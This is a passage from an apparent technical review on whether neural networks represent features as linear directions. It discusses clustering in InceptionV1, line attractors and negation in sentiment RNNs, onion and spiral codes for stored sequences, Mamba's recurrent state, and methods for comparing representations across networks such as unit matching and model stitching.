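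Researchers looked for regions of activation space with a single meaning by collecting InceptionV1's channel values at one grid position for many images and clustering similar vectors. They then inspected randomly chosen clusters that contained enough images. Most had a single meaning, such as a type of animal, but some individual units had several, including one that responded to both dog noses and metal poles.

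The researchers conclude in their summary that regions can have a single meaning while directions in general do not. Their experiment supports the claim about regions better than the claim about directions. The directions they found with non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds the activations from a small set of non-negative vectors, also had largely one meaning, both in the language model GPT-2 and in InceptionV1. The contrast is therefore mainly between clusters and single units. Similarly, Klindt and colleagues used the centres of clusters as directions and found that these scored higher than units. The experiment on regions also used a version of InceptionV1 with batch normalisation, which the original lacks and which Zhou and colleagues found to reduce the number of concepts that single units detect. Gorton took care to use the original version.

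Two further experiments tested whether the boundaries between polytopes coincide with changes of meaning. For pairs of images, the researchers counted how many later units were on for one image and off for the other, then divided that number by the distance between the two activation vectors. Pairs from different classes had more boundaries per unit of distance than pairs from the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.

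The researchers also scaled an image's activations up and down, which can change the predicted class, in one case from cougar to cheetah. They expected the class to change where boundaries were dense. Boundaries were dense between zero and the original activations, but the class also changed often at large multiples, where there were few boundaries. They consider their prediction only partly supported.

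One reply to the clustering result is that almost any account of neural networks predicts it. Networks are roughly smooth, so inputs with very similar activations should usually have similar meanings. A stricter test would take a direction with several meanings, project each input's activations onto it, and check whether each meaning occupies its own range of values. Separate ranges would be surprising if only directions mattered, and clustering whole vectors does not test for them.

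Another reply is that linear features do not require a linear network. Researchers read directions at particular layers, and the nonlinear steps between layers can turn one set of meaningful directions into another. The two views coincide if every boundary passes through the origin, because multiplying the activations by a positive number then never moves them across a boundary, so each region is a set of directions.

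The largest drawback of describing a network by regions is that regions do not combine. A cluster of photos of ducks in sunshine has, in a sense, one meaning, but it doesn't separate "duck" from "sunshine". If 20 features can each be present or absent independently, describing them by directions takes 20 vectors, while describing them by clusters takes up to 1,048,576 clusters. The researchers acknowledge that polytopes do not yet break a representation into features that people can understand independently.

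## Recurrent networks analysed on simple tasks

When a task is simple enough, researchers know in advance what a network must remember to solve it. They can then try to account for everything in the hidden state instead of searching for one feature at a time. Two studies of recurrent networks did this and got different results. Networks that classify reviews mostly kept a running total along one line. Small networks that repeat a list of symbols stored the list in a way that no set of directions could separate.

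### A running total along a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained four kinds of RNN to classify reviews as positive or negative: the LSTM, the GRU, the update gate RNN (a simpler gated network) and the simple tanh RNN. They used 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In each network, a linear readout with weights w turns the hidden state into a prediction. Unlike the LSTM with the sentiment neuron, these networks were trained on sentiment labels, so the final state had to vary along w. But training did not directly require the networks to keep a running total along that direction as they processed the text.

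In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance of the hidden states over 1,000 test reviews. In an untrained LSTM reading the same reviews, the hidden states varied along many more dimensions.

To find out how the states move, Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points, the states h* for which F(h*, 0) = h*, where F is the network's update rule and 0 means no input. They started from states the network had visited while reading and adjusted each one to minimise ‖h − F(h, 0)‖². This gave about 500 approximate fixed points for each network, which lay along a thin curve whose main axis was aligned with w. When the LSTM started from a typical state and received no input, its state almost stopped moving within a few steps.

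A network with a line of resting states can store a number as a position on the line, and the number stays the same until a word changes it. The line is called a line attractor if the network also returns to it after a small push off the line.

To check that the line works this way, the researchers linearised the network, which means replacing F near a fixed point with its best linear approximation:

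Δh(t) = J Δh(t−1) + K x(t).

Here Δh is the displacement from the fixed point, J describes how a small displacement carries over to the next step, and K describes how a word x moves the state. Along an eigenvector of J, each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue λ, so after k steps λᵏ of it remains. The time constant 1/|ln|λ|| is the number of steps the displacement takes to shrink to 37% of its starting size. This is about 10 steps for λ = 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999, so an eigenvalue very close to 1 gives the network a long memory.

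In the Yelp LSTM, the displacement that was slowest to decay had a time constant of about 1,000 words. The next two had time constants of about 100 words, and the rest had shorter ones. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over that length, a displacement along the slowest direction keeps 84% of its size, and a displacement along either of the next two keeps 17%.

Each eigenvalue has two eigenvectors. The right eigenvector r is the direction of the lasting displacement. The left eigenvector ℓ measures how much of a push will last, through the dot product ℓ · Kx. So r is a writing vector and ℓ is a reading vector, like the pairs in the smiling and glasses example, except that here they come from the network's own update rule.

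For example, let J have the rows (1, 0.25) and (0, 0.5). Every state (s, 0) is then a fixed point, and the eigenvalue 1 has r = (1, 0) and ℓ = (1, 0.5). Suppose "great" pushes the state by (1, 2). Since ℓ · (1, 2) = 2, the push should end up as 2 units along r. The displacement goes from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1) to (1.75, 0.5) and on towards (2, 0), as expected. Suppose "table" pushes the state by (0.5, −1). This push is half as long as the first, but it decays to zero because its dot product with ℓ is 0.

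The trained networks behaved much like this. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the weights of a separate bag-of-words classifier, which classifies a review only by the words it contains, to choose positive, negative and neutral words. The value of ℓ · Kx had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral words. The vector r was far more closely aligned with the line of fixed points than random vectors were. A word such as "delicious" therefore moves the state along the line, where it stays, and the readout measures how far it has moved.

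This is better evidence that the network uses a direction than an accurate probe, because J and K come from the network's own update rule. The linear description is only local, though. Predicting the next state from the nearest fixed point gave an error of about 10%, and the errors built up over a review until the linearised LSTM classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the poor result came from the approximation, not from a limit of linear models.

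The same mechanism appeared in nearly all combinations of network and dataset. In one exception, a simple tanh RNN trained on Yelp, the hidden state oscillated.

The task also made a simple solution likely. On IMDB, the bag-of-words classifier scored 88.5%, better than all four RNNs (86.9% to 88.0%). This suggests that counting good and bad words is nearly enough for the task, and a network can track that count along one line. The result shows that quite different recurrent networks find a linear solution when the task has one, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where a network must remember several things in order.

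### How "not" changes the next word

Word order still matters a little in reviews. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews. A GRU's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model. A running total cannot explain this loss, since it is the same in any word order.

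They first trained RNNs on an invented language. Its ordinary words had values between −2 and 2. One modifier doubled the value of the next word, and another flipped the sign of the next four. The network again had a line of fixed points, and ordinary words moved the state along it. The modifiers pushed the state off the line, where it stayed for one step after the doubling word and four steps after the flipping word. While the state was off the line, an ordinary word changed the total by a different amount than it did on the line.

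To find modifiers in real reviews, they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed K, the matrix that determines how the next word moves the state. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two" and "poisoning". Two directions at right angles to the line accounted for 96.2% of the variance among the states that followed these words. In the plane formed by these directions, the states after negations were on one side and those after intensifiers on the other. After a modifier, the state drifted back to the line, with average time constants of 2.6 words along one direction and 4.3 along the other.

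The first two principal components of the hidden states did not contain these movements, so keeping only the components with the most variance would have discarded the part of the state that handles negation.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo summarised the effect of context in a formula. If d is the displacement from the line, then

K(d) ≈ K₀ + (m₁ · d)A₁ + (m₂ · d)A₂ + …,

where K₀ applies on the line, each m is a direction off it, and each A is a fixed matrix. Two of these extra terms captured 96% of the variation in K between modifiers, and three captured 98%. The dot products are ordinary linear readings, but the network multiplies them by the next word instead of adding them to the total.

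As an example with invented numbers, let n be the reading for negation, equal to 1 just after "not", and let "good" add 1 − 2n to the total. Then "good" alone adds 1 and "not good" adds −1. If n fades with a time constant of 4.3 words, it is 0.79 after one more word, so "not a good" adds −0.58. With five words in between, n is 0.31 and "good" adds 0.38, because the negation has mostly faded. Negation has a direction in this example, but no single vector describes the effect of "good" on the total, because that effect depends on n.

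Interventions support this account. Removing the state's component in the modifier plane at every step disrupted the handling of context but left the counting of good and bad words intact. A more precise test targeted the GRU's initial state, which has a component in the plane that makes the opening words of a review count for more. Removing that component lowered test accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, but the loss is credible because removing a random two-dimensional component had no effect.

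The researchers also added fading modifiers to the bag-of-words model and gave extra weight to the beginning and end of a review. These changes raised the model's accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, compared with 95.84% for the GRU. A few directions and their interactions therefore explain about 90% of the GRU's advantage. The simple tanh RNN had no such advantage. Shuffling the words hardly affected it, and it gave similar predictions for "awesome" and "not awesome".

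### Swapping parts of a hidden state

Sentiment is one number, but to repeat a list, a network must store every token and its position, which takes about 44 bits for nine tokens from an alphabet of 30. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs of six sizes, five at each size, to read one to nine random tokens and then write them out in the same order. While writing, the network receives each output as its next input. The networks with 48 units reproduced 95% of new sequences exactly, those with 64 units 97%, and all larger ones practically 100%.

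A GRU updates its hidden state by

h(t) = (1 − z(t)) ⊙ h(t−1) + z(t) ⊙ u(t),

where u(t) is new content computed from the input and the old state. (A second gate controls how much the old state affects u.) The update gate z(t) has a value between 0 and 1 for every unit. At 1, the unit takes the new content and forgets the old, and at 0 it keeps what it has.

The researchers expected each position in the list to have its own subspace, a set of directions that holds the token at that position and nothing else. To test this, they used a variant of distributed alignment search, a method that learns which subspace to swap between two hidden states:

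1. Take a target sequence such as b d a c, and choose some positions at random, here the first and third.
2. Make a base sequence by replacing the tokens at those positions, for example x d y c.
3. Make a source sequence by keeping those tokens and replacing the others, for example b k a m.
4. Run both through the GRU and keep the two final hidden states.
5. Rotate both states with a learned matrix, and use a learned table to assign each new coordinate to one position or to none.
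6. In the base's state, overwrite the coordinates for the first and third positions with the source's, and rotate back.
7. Let the GRU write out a sequence from the edited state. The swap succeeds only if the result is exactly b d a c.

Training adjusts the rotation and the table but leaves the GRU frozen. Because the rotation is learned, the subspaces do not have to align with individual units.

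The researchers also tried assigning a subspace to each pair of neighbouring tokens. Pairs would be useful to this network because it receives its own last output as input. After writing d, it could find a stored pair that begins with d and write the second member. For a third method, the onion edit, the researchers assumed that position is stored as scale.

| Success rate (%) by number of units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
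|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, one subspace per token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swap, one subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

At 1,024 units, every position has its own subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. At 256 units, the hypothesis appears to hold only if the feature is taken to be a pair of tokens rather than a single token. At 48 and 64 units, neither swapping single tokens nor swapping pairs works.

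Swaps of single tokens are a harder test than onion edits because they change about half the positions at once, while an onion edit changes only one. This doesn't explain the failure in small networks, because swaps of pairs, like onion edits, change one token at a time, and they succeeded only 1% of the time.

### Position stored as scale

The update gates gave Csordás and colleagues a clue to what the small networks were doing. In networks with 1,024 units, the gates of different units closed abruptly at different positions, so each unit stopped updating and kept the content of a particular part of the list. In networks with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together.

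A gate that closes gradually stores tokens at different scales. Suppose a unit starts at 0 and its gate is 0.5 for the first token and 0.1 for the second. The first token's content enters with weight 0.5, and the second step reduces this to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The second token's content enters the same unit with weight 0.1, so the first token's weight is 4.5 times as large.

A simpler version of the idea stores the digits 3 and 7 as the single number 3.7. The whole part gives the first digit, and subtracting it and multiplying the remaining 0.7 by 10 gives the second. But no linear readout ax + b of the stored number x isolates the second digit. Such a readout would have to return 7 for both 3.7 and 4.7, which requires a = 0, and then it would return the same value for every number. If all pairs of digits are equally common, the best linear readout for each digit explains about 99% of the variation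 in the first digit and 1% in the second.

The same holds when tokens are vectors. If the state is E(first) + 0.1 E(second), where E gives each token its vector, any direction that responds to a 7 in second place responds ten times as strongly to a 7 in first place. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network must remove one layer to reach the next. It outputs the token with the largest scale, receives that token back as input, and subtracts it from the state, so that the next token dominates. They built a toy network that stores tokens this way, each at 0.4 times the scale of the one before, so all the later tokens together have at most 0.67 times the scale of the current one. All five copies they trained repeated every test sequence correctly.

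To edit a real GRU, they learned a vector E for each token and a scale for each position j:

h′ = h + s(j) ⊙ (E(new) − E(old)), with s(j) = gγʲ + βj + b.

The parameters g, γ, β and b are vectors with one value per unit, and γʲ makes the scale shrink from one position to the next. In the digit example, changing the 7 to a 2 means adding 0.1 × (2 − 7) = −0.5, which turns 3.7 into 3.2. The same step works whatever the first digit is. When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, so that the scale could no longer shrink exponentially, success at 64 units fell from 87% to 21%.

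In these networks, adding a fixed vector reliably changes the second token, even though a linear readout cannot isolate that token. By contrast, probing studies usually find features that are easy to read but hard to edit.

Probes of the 64-unit networks fit this account. A linear probe recovered the whole sequence from the final state 1% of the time, and a nonlinear probe that also predicted all positions at once did so 4% of the time. A probe that identified and removed one token at a time reached 97%. The 1% figure somewhat overstates the linear probe's failure, because one wrong token makes the whole sequence count as wrong. A probe that read each token correctly 40% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five tokens right about 1% of the time.

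### What the onion code refutes

If the strong form of the hypothesis is that all features are directions, the small GRUs are a counterexample. Their task requires the feature "the second token is 7", and they demonstrably store it, but no direction in the final hidden state isolates it.

Much of the linear account still holds. Each token still has a vector, the state is still roughly a sum of these vectors, and the GRU's output layer is a linear classifier. Once the network has written the first token and removed it from the state, that classifier can read the second. The token is therefore linearly readable at the step where the network uses it but not at the step where the researchers looked, so any claim that the feature is linear has to specify the step. An onion code also gives access to tokens only in order, which suits copying a list but would be a poor way to store facts that a network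 might need at any moment.

Csordás and colleagues attribute the effect of size to capacity. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, and 64 dimensions cannot give each its own orthogonal direction. An onion code needs only 30 directions at nine scales. But capacity is not the whole explanation, because 64 units are enough for a linear solution. They also trained GRUs that did not receive their own output while writing and so could not peel. With 64 units, these networks still repeated practically every sequence, using a linear code. Swaps of pairs succeeded 95% of the time, and a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences. Networks of that size that can peel evidently learn the onion code instead, and networks with far more units learn separate subspaces even though they could peel.

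Onion edits also succeeded 94% of the time at 1,024 units, where the swaps show that each position has its own subspace. The researchers suggest that the edit can imitate a code with separate subspaces because it learns a separate scale for every unit. If some units fade early and others late, their combination can approximate gates that shut one after another. A successful onion edit alone is therefore poor evidence for an onion code. The case for an onion code in the small networks also depends on the failed swaps, the gates and the probes.

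With separate scales, a token also may not keep the same direction at every position. If the vector for a change of token is (1, 1) and the two units fade by factors of 0.5 and 0.9 per position, the edit is (0.5, 0.9) at the first position and (0.03, 0.59) at the fifth. The angle between these two edits is 26 degrees.

### Sums of tokens and positions

An older study of a similar task seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) trained GRUs with 60 units to copy lists of up to six digits. They tried to reproduce each final state with a formula that assigns a vector f to each digit and a vector p to each position, multiplies every entry of f by every entry of p, sums the resulting matrices over the list, and applies one linear map. They then replaced the part of the network that reads the list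 with this formula and left the part that writes it unchanged. This hybrid copied more than 99% of lists correctly when each position was counted from both ends of the list, 87% when it was counted only from the left, and 11% when it was counted only from the right.

This result is compatible with an onion code because the formula covers both solutions. If the position vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the products put the two digits in separate coordinates, and a linear readout can isolate either one. If the position vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0.1, the formula gives 3.7. A close fit shows that the state is a sum of contributions from each digit in its place, but a linear readout can separate them only if the position vectors are linearly independent. The copying task was also less crowded, with 60 combinations of digit and position for 60 units.

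McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, extended the method to other kinds of network, including seven large language models, and again found that the formula could replace the original representations with little change in behaviour. They point out that the simplest version of the linear hypothesis has trouble with word order, because if a sentence were just the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be identical. Giving "cats as subject" and "cats as object" unrelated directions would solve this, but the network would have to learn every combination separately. Their formula, by contrast, predicted the representations of words even in roles it had not been fitted on.

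### A partial replication with English words

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (October 2026), Momeni, Fried and colleagues tested the onion code in a 128-unit LSTM. The network, taken from an earlier study, had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, each given as a sequence of phonemes (speech sounds).

The change in the LSTM's state was largest for the first phoneme and got smaller with each later one, which fits the onion account. But under that account only scale marks position, so a phoneme should move the state in the same direction wherever it occurs. In the LSTM, a phoneme's directions were similar at neighbouring positions but nearly perpendicular at distant ones.

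Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a "spiral" code, in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates as the phoneme moves later in the word. To compare the two codes, they changed one phoneme in the stored word, for example turning "ant" into "ast", and checked whether the LSTM produced exactly the intended sequence. They also tried swapping learned subspaces, with one for each position or one for each pair of neighbouring positions.

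| Success rate (%) | Swap, one position | Swap, two positions | Onion edit | Spiral edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word to invented word | 0 | 17 | 63 | 72 |
| Invented word to real word | 10 | 23 | 90 | 93 |

The swaps mostly failed, as they had in the small GRUs. The spiral edit did better than the onion edit, mainly from the fourth position onwards, and has fewer parameters for position. Adding turning to an edit whose scale could only shrink raised success from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the original onion edit lowered success from 65% to 62%. The combined edit could have learned not to turn, so part of the difference between these edits must reflect how well each one trains. However, the eight-point gain is larger than this unexplained three-point loss.

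The language's phoneme patterns also affected the edits. Success rose from 72% to 87% when the researchers excluded target words with three-phoneme sequences that never occur in the training words. How the network stores a word therefore depends partly on which phonemes usually follow one another, which experiments on random tokens could not have revealed.

A spiral is intermediate between an onion and a set of separate subspaces. If a phoneme's directions at the first and sixth positions are nearly at right angles, a linear readout can distinguish those two positions, even though it would confuse the first with the second. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the angle grows in larger networks, which would connect the small GRUs to the large ones. They studied only one trained network, so the spiral could be specific to its size, its architecture or English.

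### State-space models

Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly to learn about state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. They suspected that onion codes could arise in those models too, but did not test this. Later research on Mamba is indirectly relevant.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) analyses a circuit that stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. The circuit represents one token of each pair by a vector x and the other by a key B, and its state is the sum of the products x(τ)B(τ)ᵀ over all earlier steps τ. Multiplying the state by a query C gives the sum of x(τ)(B(τ) · C). If the query matches one key and is nearly orthogonal to the rest, the result is close to the x paired with that key. The circuit therefore distinguishes its memories by the directions of their keys and can retrieve them in any order. The stored pairs resemble those in the medium-sized GRUs.

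*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports that concepts stay readable in Mamba's recurrent state long after the text that evoked them. One prompt given to Mamba-2 contained the words "Space Needle", followed by a question about the northern border of the state where it stands. At one layer, "Seattle" ranked first in a readout of the recurrent state at every step from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream (the activations that pass from layer to layer), it dropped out of the top 100 at the words "its northern border".

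Mamba's state may still have something like layers because it forgets older tokens. According to *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025), earlier work found that a token's influence decays exponentially with distance. If all coordinates faded at the same rate and tokens had the same directions at every step, the state would be layered like an onion, with the newest token outermost. That would make reversing a list easier than repeating it.

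A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. *LaTIM* (2025) trained Mamba models with 13 million parameters to repeat strings of 50 tokens, to study which input tokens influence each output. Applying subspace swaps and onion edits to similar models with several state sizes would show whether they store position by direction, by scale or by both.

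## Comparing directions between networks

Almost all the evidence so far comes from studying one network at a time. Researchers have found linear features in CNNs, RNNs and GANs, so it is tempting to conclude that these networks all learn the same thing. That conclusion mixes three claims:

1. Different networks each have some linear features.
2. They have the same features.
3. A linear map turns one network's activations into another's.

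Researchers can look for linear features by probing or editing each network separately, but to find out whether two networks share a feature, they have to run both on the same inputs and check whether a reading in one rises and falls with a reading in the other. To test for a linear map between the two networks' activations, they fit one on some inputs and measure how well it works on new inputs.

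Two networks can both have linear features but share none, as when one has directions for stripes and wheels and the other for fur and windows. They can also share some features while the rest of their activations are unrelated, so no linear map relates the two spaces. If an invertible linear map does relate them, any feature that can be read out linearly from one network can be read out linearly from the other, but there may be no such features. For example, two small GRUs that both store lists in the onion code of Csordás and colleagues could be related exactly by such a map, though neither would have a direction for the second token.

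### Which changes leave a representation the same

Before comparing two representations, one has to decide which differences don't matter. The order of the units clearly shouldn't matter, but it is less clear whether stretching the space should. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that every claim about linear representation depends on this choice and that most studies leave it unstated. (A group, in mathematics, is a set of changes that one can combine and undo.) They compare three groups, each containing the one before:

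| Changes that count as harmless | Examples of what stays the same |
|---|---|
| Shifts, rotations and reflections | Distances, the length of an edit |
| These, plus scaling every coordinate equally | Angles, cosines, nearest neighbours |
| Any invertible linear map, plus shifts | Linear readability, the dimension of a subspace |

Suppose one network represents smiling along (1, 0) and glasses along (0, 1). A face with a smile of strength 2 and glasses of strength 1 has the activations (2, 1). A second network is identical, except that it adds the second coordinate to the first, so that (a, b) becomes (a + b, b). The same face has the activations (3, 1) in this network. A linear probe can still recover both features exactly, since (1, −1) · (3, 1) = 2 and (0, 1) · (3, 1) = 1. But the glasses direction is (1, 1) in the second network, so the angle between the two features is 45 degrees instead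 of 90. Comparing angles would therefore reveal a difference between the two representations that comparing probe accuracies would miss.

The angle between the two reading vectors has grown from 90 to 135 degrees. When a matrix A transforms the activations, writing directions transform by A and reading vectors by the inverse transpose of A. Yao and colleagues therefore treat probe vectors and editing vectors as different kinds of object, although both are stored as lists of d numbers.

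The architecture limits the choice of group. If later weights can cancel a change to the activations, so that the network's outputs stay exactly the same, then anything the change alters is not a property of the function the network computes. One such change, as with SeFa, is to rescale a channel after its ReLU. Doubling the first channel turns the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are 53 degrees apart. The cosine between two directions in such a layer therefore depends partly on how the channels happen to be scaled. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one particular set of trained weights are facts about that network, but say that a more general claim requires showing that the angles recur across training runs.

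A group of maps can also be too large to be useful. If a layer has at least as many units as there are test images, an invertible linear map can generally make its activations on those images match those of any other layer of the same width, or even noise. Perfect probes have the same problem, and in both cases testing on new images exposes it.

Yao and colleagues apply the argument to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that large models are converging on a shared representation of the world. Convergence on a small sample is nearly trivial if representations count as equivalent whenever an invertible linear map relates them. If only shifts, rotations and reflections are allowed, models of different widths generally cannot converge. The usual measures of convergence fall between these two standards in strictness, mostly because of how people define similarity scores.

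### Matching one unit with another

The strictest common test is to search for pairs of single units, one from each network, with correlated activations. Correlation doesn't depend on each unit's scale or average level, and the search doesn't depend on the units' order. These are roughly the properties of a ReLU layer that can change without affecting the output, so the test suits CNNs.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a network like AlexNet on the same ImageNet photographs, from different random starting weights. All four reached about 58.7% accuracy. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly over the validation images. They also paired the units one-to-one, and most of the well-matched units kept the same partner.

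They then dropped the restriction to pairs and predicted each unit from a weighted sum of all the units in the other network's layer, with an L1 penalty on the weights. The table gives the lowest prediction error they obtained with any penalty.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with a match above 0.5 | Error of the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83% | 0.162 |
| 2 | 256 | 63% | 0.337 |
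| 3 | 384 | 37% | 0.383 |
| 4 | 384 | 8% | 0.423 |
| 5 | 256 | 25% | 0.436 |

The cut-off of 0.5 is well above the correlation expected if the axes were arbitrary. If the second network held the same information in 256 randomly rotated coordinates, and the units were uncorrelated and equally variable, a typical unit's best match would have a correlation of only about 0.2. The high share of matched units in the first layer therefore supports what the rotation tests in Network Dissection found, that single units are special directions in a CNN. However, hardly any unit in the fourth layer has a close counterpart.

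A unit may lack a partner because the other network has not learned its feature or has spread it over several units. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for faces and another five, which would leave one of the six without a partner. The weighted sums show that spreading occurs in the first two layers. With a penalty that removed most of the weights, an average of 4.7 units was enough to predict each first-layer unit reasonably well. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted each unit nearly as well as all 256 did.

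The weighted sums predicted poorly in the later layers. With the heaviest penalty, the error was between 0.48 and 0.52 in every layer, so 0.5 is probably close to the error of predicting nothing. An unrestricted map can reproduce any sparse one, so the best map without a penalty should do at least as well as one with a penalty. But the fifth layer's error was 0.484 without a penalty and 0.436 with a moderate one. The fitting procedure had evidently not found the best map, as Li and colleagues also suspect. Their results are good evidence of shared features in early layers, but they don't show that later layers are unrelated.

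*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended unit matching to networks with different architectures and purposes. It covered eight models: three versions of ResNet-50 (trained on class labels, without labels, and on captions), two vision transformers trained without labels, and the generators BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL. The matching worked as follows:

1. Generate 1,600 images with a GAN and record its activation maps.
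2. Run the images through another model and record that model's activation maps.
3. Resize the maps to a common grid and correlate every unit of the GAN with every unit of the other model, over all images and positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five nearest neighbours.
5. Repeat this for the other models, and keep the GAN units that have a partner in all of them.
6. Group GAN units that match each other, so that several units for one concept count once.

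About 50 concepts typically remained, including heads, hands, contours and the colour red. The method didn't need labelled concepts, so it could also find shared features without an obvious name, such as patterns of shading.

The study does not report what share of all units matched or how many would match by chance. The chance level matters because the matching rule can pair many units even when their similarity scores are random. Suppose that two networks have N units each and that every pair gets an independent random similarity score. A pair consists of mutual nearest neighbours if its score is the highest among the 2N − 1 pairs that include either unit, which has a probability of 1/(2N − 1). There are N² pairs, so about N/2 of them would match by chance, and accepting five neighbours instead of one would increase that number. Real correlations are not independent, and requiring a partner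 in several models removes many chance matches, but the number of chance matches still has to be measured.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured how the number of matched neurons changes with the size of transformers, using single nearest neighbours to find matches. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with network size. In trained language and vision models, the number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share falls by about 60%. The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models.

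Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for neurons. Each of the most useful features has a neuron that represents little else, so these features are easy to match. The rest share neurons in a way that differs between networks. If this is right, the falling share of matched neurons doesn't mean that larger networks have less in common, because two networks could represent the same feature along directions that mix many neurons, and a comparison of single neurons would miss it.

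Some evidence suggests that the matches in *Rosetta Neurons* are not coincidental. The paper searched for StyleGAN-XL codes that would reproduce 5,000 ImageNet photographs. When the search also favoured codes that made the generator's units respond as their matches did to the photograph, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, rose from 13.99 to 15.42. Lowering matched activations and searching for a code that produced the lowered values could empty a glass of beer or remove food from a plate, whereas editing the units directly had caused artefacts in large generators.

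Units that match across networks can still be mislabeled. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, units in both StyleGAN-XL and a ResNet-50 were active where the tongue would have been. They may respond to the surroundings in which a tongue usually appears rather than to the tongue itself. Correlation between the two networks cannot reveal this mistake, because both respond to the same cue.

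### Joining two networks with a linear layer

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, took the lower layers of a trained network B and the upper layers of a trained network A, and put a small new layer between them. In CNNs, the new layer applies the same linear map to the channels at every grid position. They froze everything else and trained the new layer to make the combined network classify images correctly. The stitching penalty is

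error of the combined network − error of A.

A penalty near zero means that the upper layers of A work about as well with B's activations as with A's. Bansal and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture but different random starts could be joined at any layer with a penalty of at most 3 percentage points. The penalty was at most 5 points for versions of ResNet-50 trained with and without labels. When the lower layers came from an untrained network, the penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the new layer alone could not account for the low penalties between trained networks.

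These results are much more favourable than those Li and colleagues got with weighted sums, even in late layers. The two studies used different architectures, but they also used different tests. A weighted sum has to reproduce all of the other network's activations, whereas a stitch has to preserve only what the upper layers use. If B had 1,000 extra channels of random noise, no weighted sum could predict them, but the stitching layer could ignore them.

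Bansal and colleagues also found that a network trained on 10,000 images had lower error when they replaced its lower layers with layers trained on 25,000. The larger training set had evidently produced better features in a form that the weaker network could already use.

However, a successful stitch does not show that the two networks represent the same features. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined layers at different depths in small ResNets and found that a late layer of one network could feed an early layer of another with high accuracy, even when the two layers were far apart in depth. They suspect that the stitching layer produces activations that differ from those the upper layers normally receive but lead to similar results.

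This is plausible for a task with ten classes. A late layer has already separated the classes, so the stitching layer may only need to map each class to some pattern that the upper layers assign to that class. Directions for fur and stripes in one network need not have counterparts in the other. The untrained control doesn't rule this out, because an untrained network has not separated the classes. A stricter test would pass a direction for stripes in B through the stitching layer and check whether it also works as a stripes direction in A.

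### A linear map from a classifier to a generator

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, connected a CNN classifier to a GAN. They generated 5,000 images for each of several classes with StyleGAN-XL, ran them through ResNet-50, and recorded the 2,048 activations r in its second-to-last layer. They then predicted the generator's intermediate code w from r. Their main map is an ordinary least-squares regression, so it is linear:

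w ≈ Mr + b.

For new generated images, the predicted codes were close to the true ones and produced pictures that looked much like the originals. The error was significantly lower than for randomly selected images. If those random images can belong to any class, a map that recovered only the class would also beat this baseline. A comparison with other images of the same class would better show how much the map preserves of features such as pose and colour.

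Because the map is linear, every unit of the classifier has a direction in the generator's W space. Raising unit i by α always adds α times the i-th column of M to the code. Wehrheim and colleagues generated pictures along these directions and found units that changed a dog's legs or ears, or the size of a mushroom's cap. Other units changed several parts of the animal at once. Some edits also changed the class that the classifier predicted for the picture.

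This result is stronger evidence of a shared linear structure than finding directions separately in a CNN and a GAN, because one set of weights has to work for thousands of images. It does not show that the two spaces are equivalent, since the map runs only from the classifier to the generator, covers a few classes at a time, and uses only images that the generator can make and the classifier recognises correctly. Wehrheim and colleagues report that the method does not yet extend to vision transformers.

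### One dictionary for several networks

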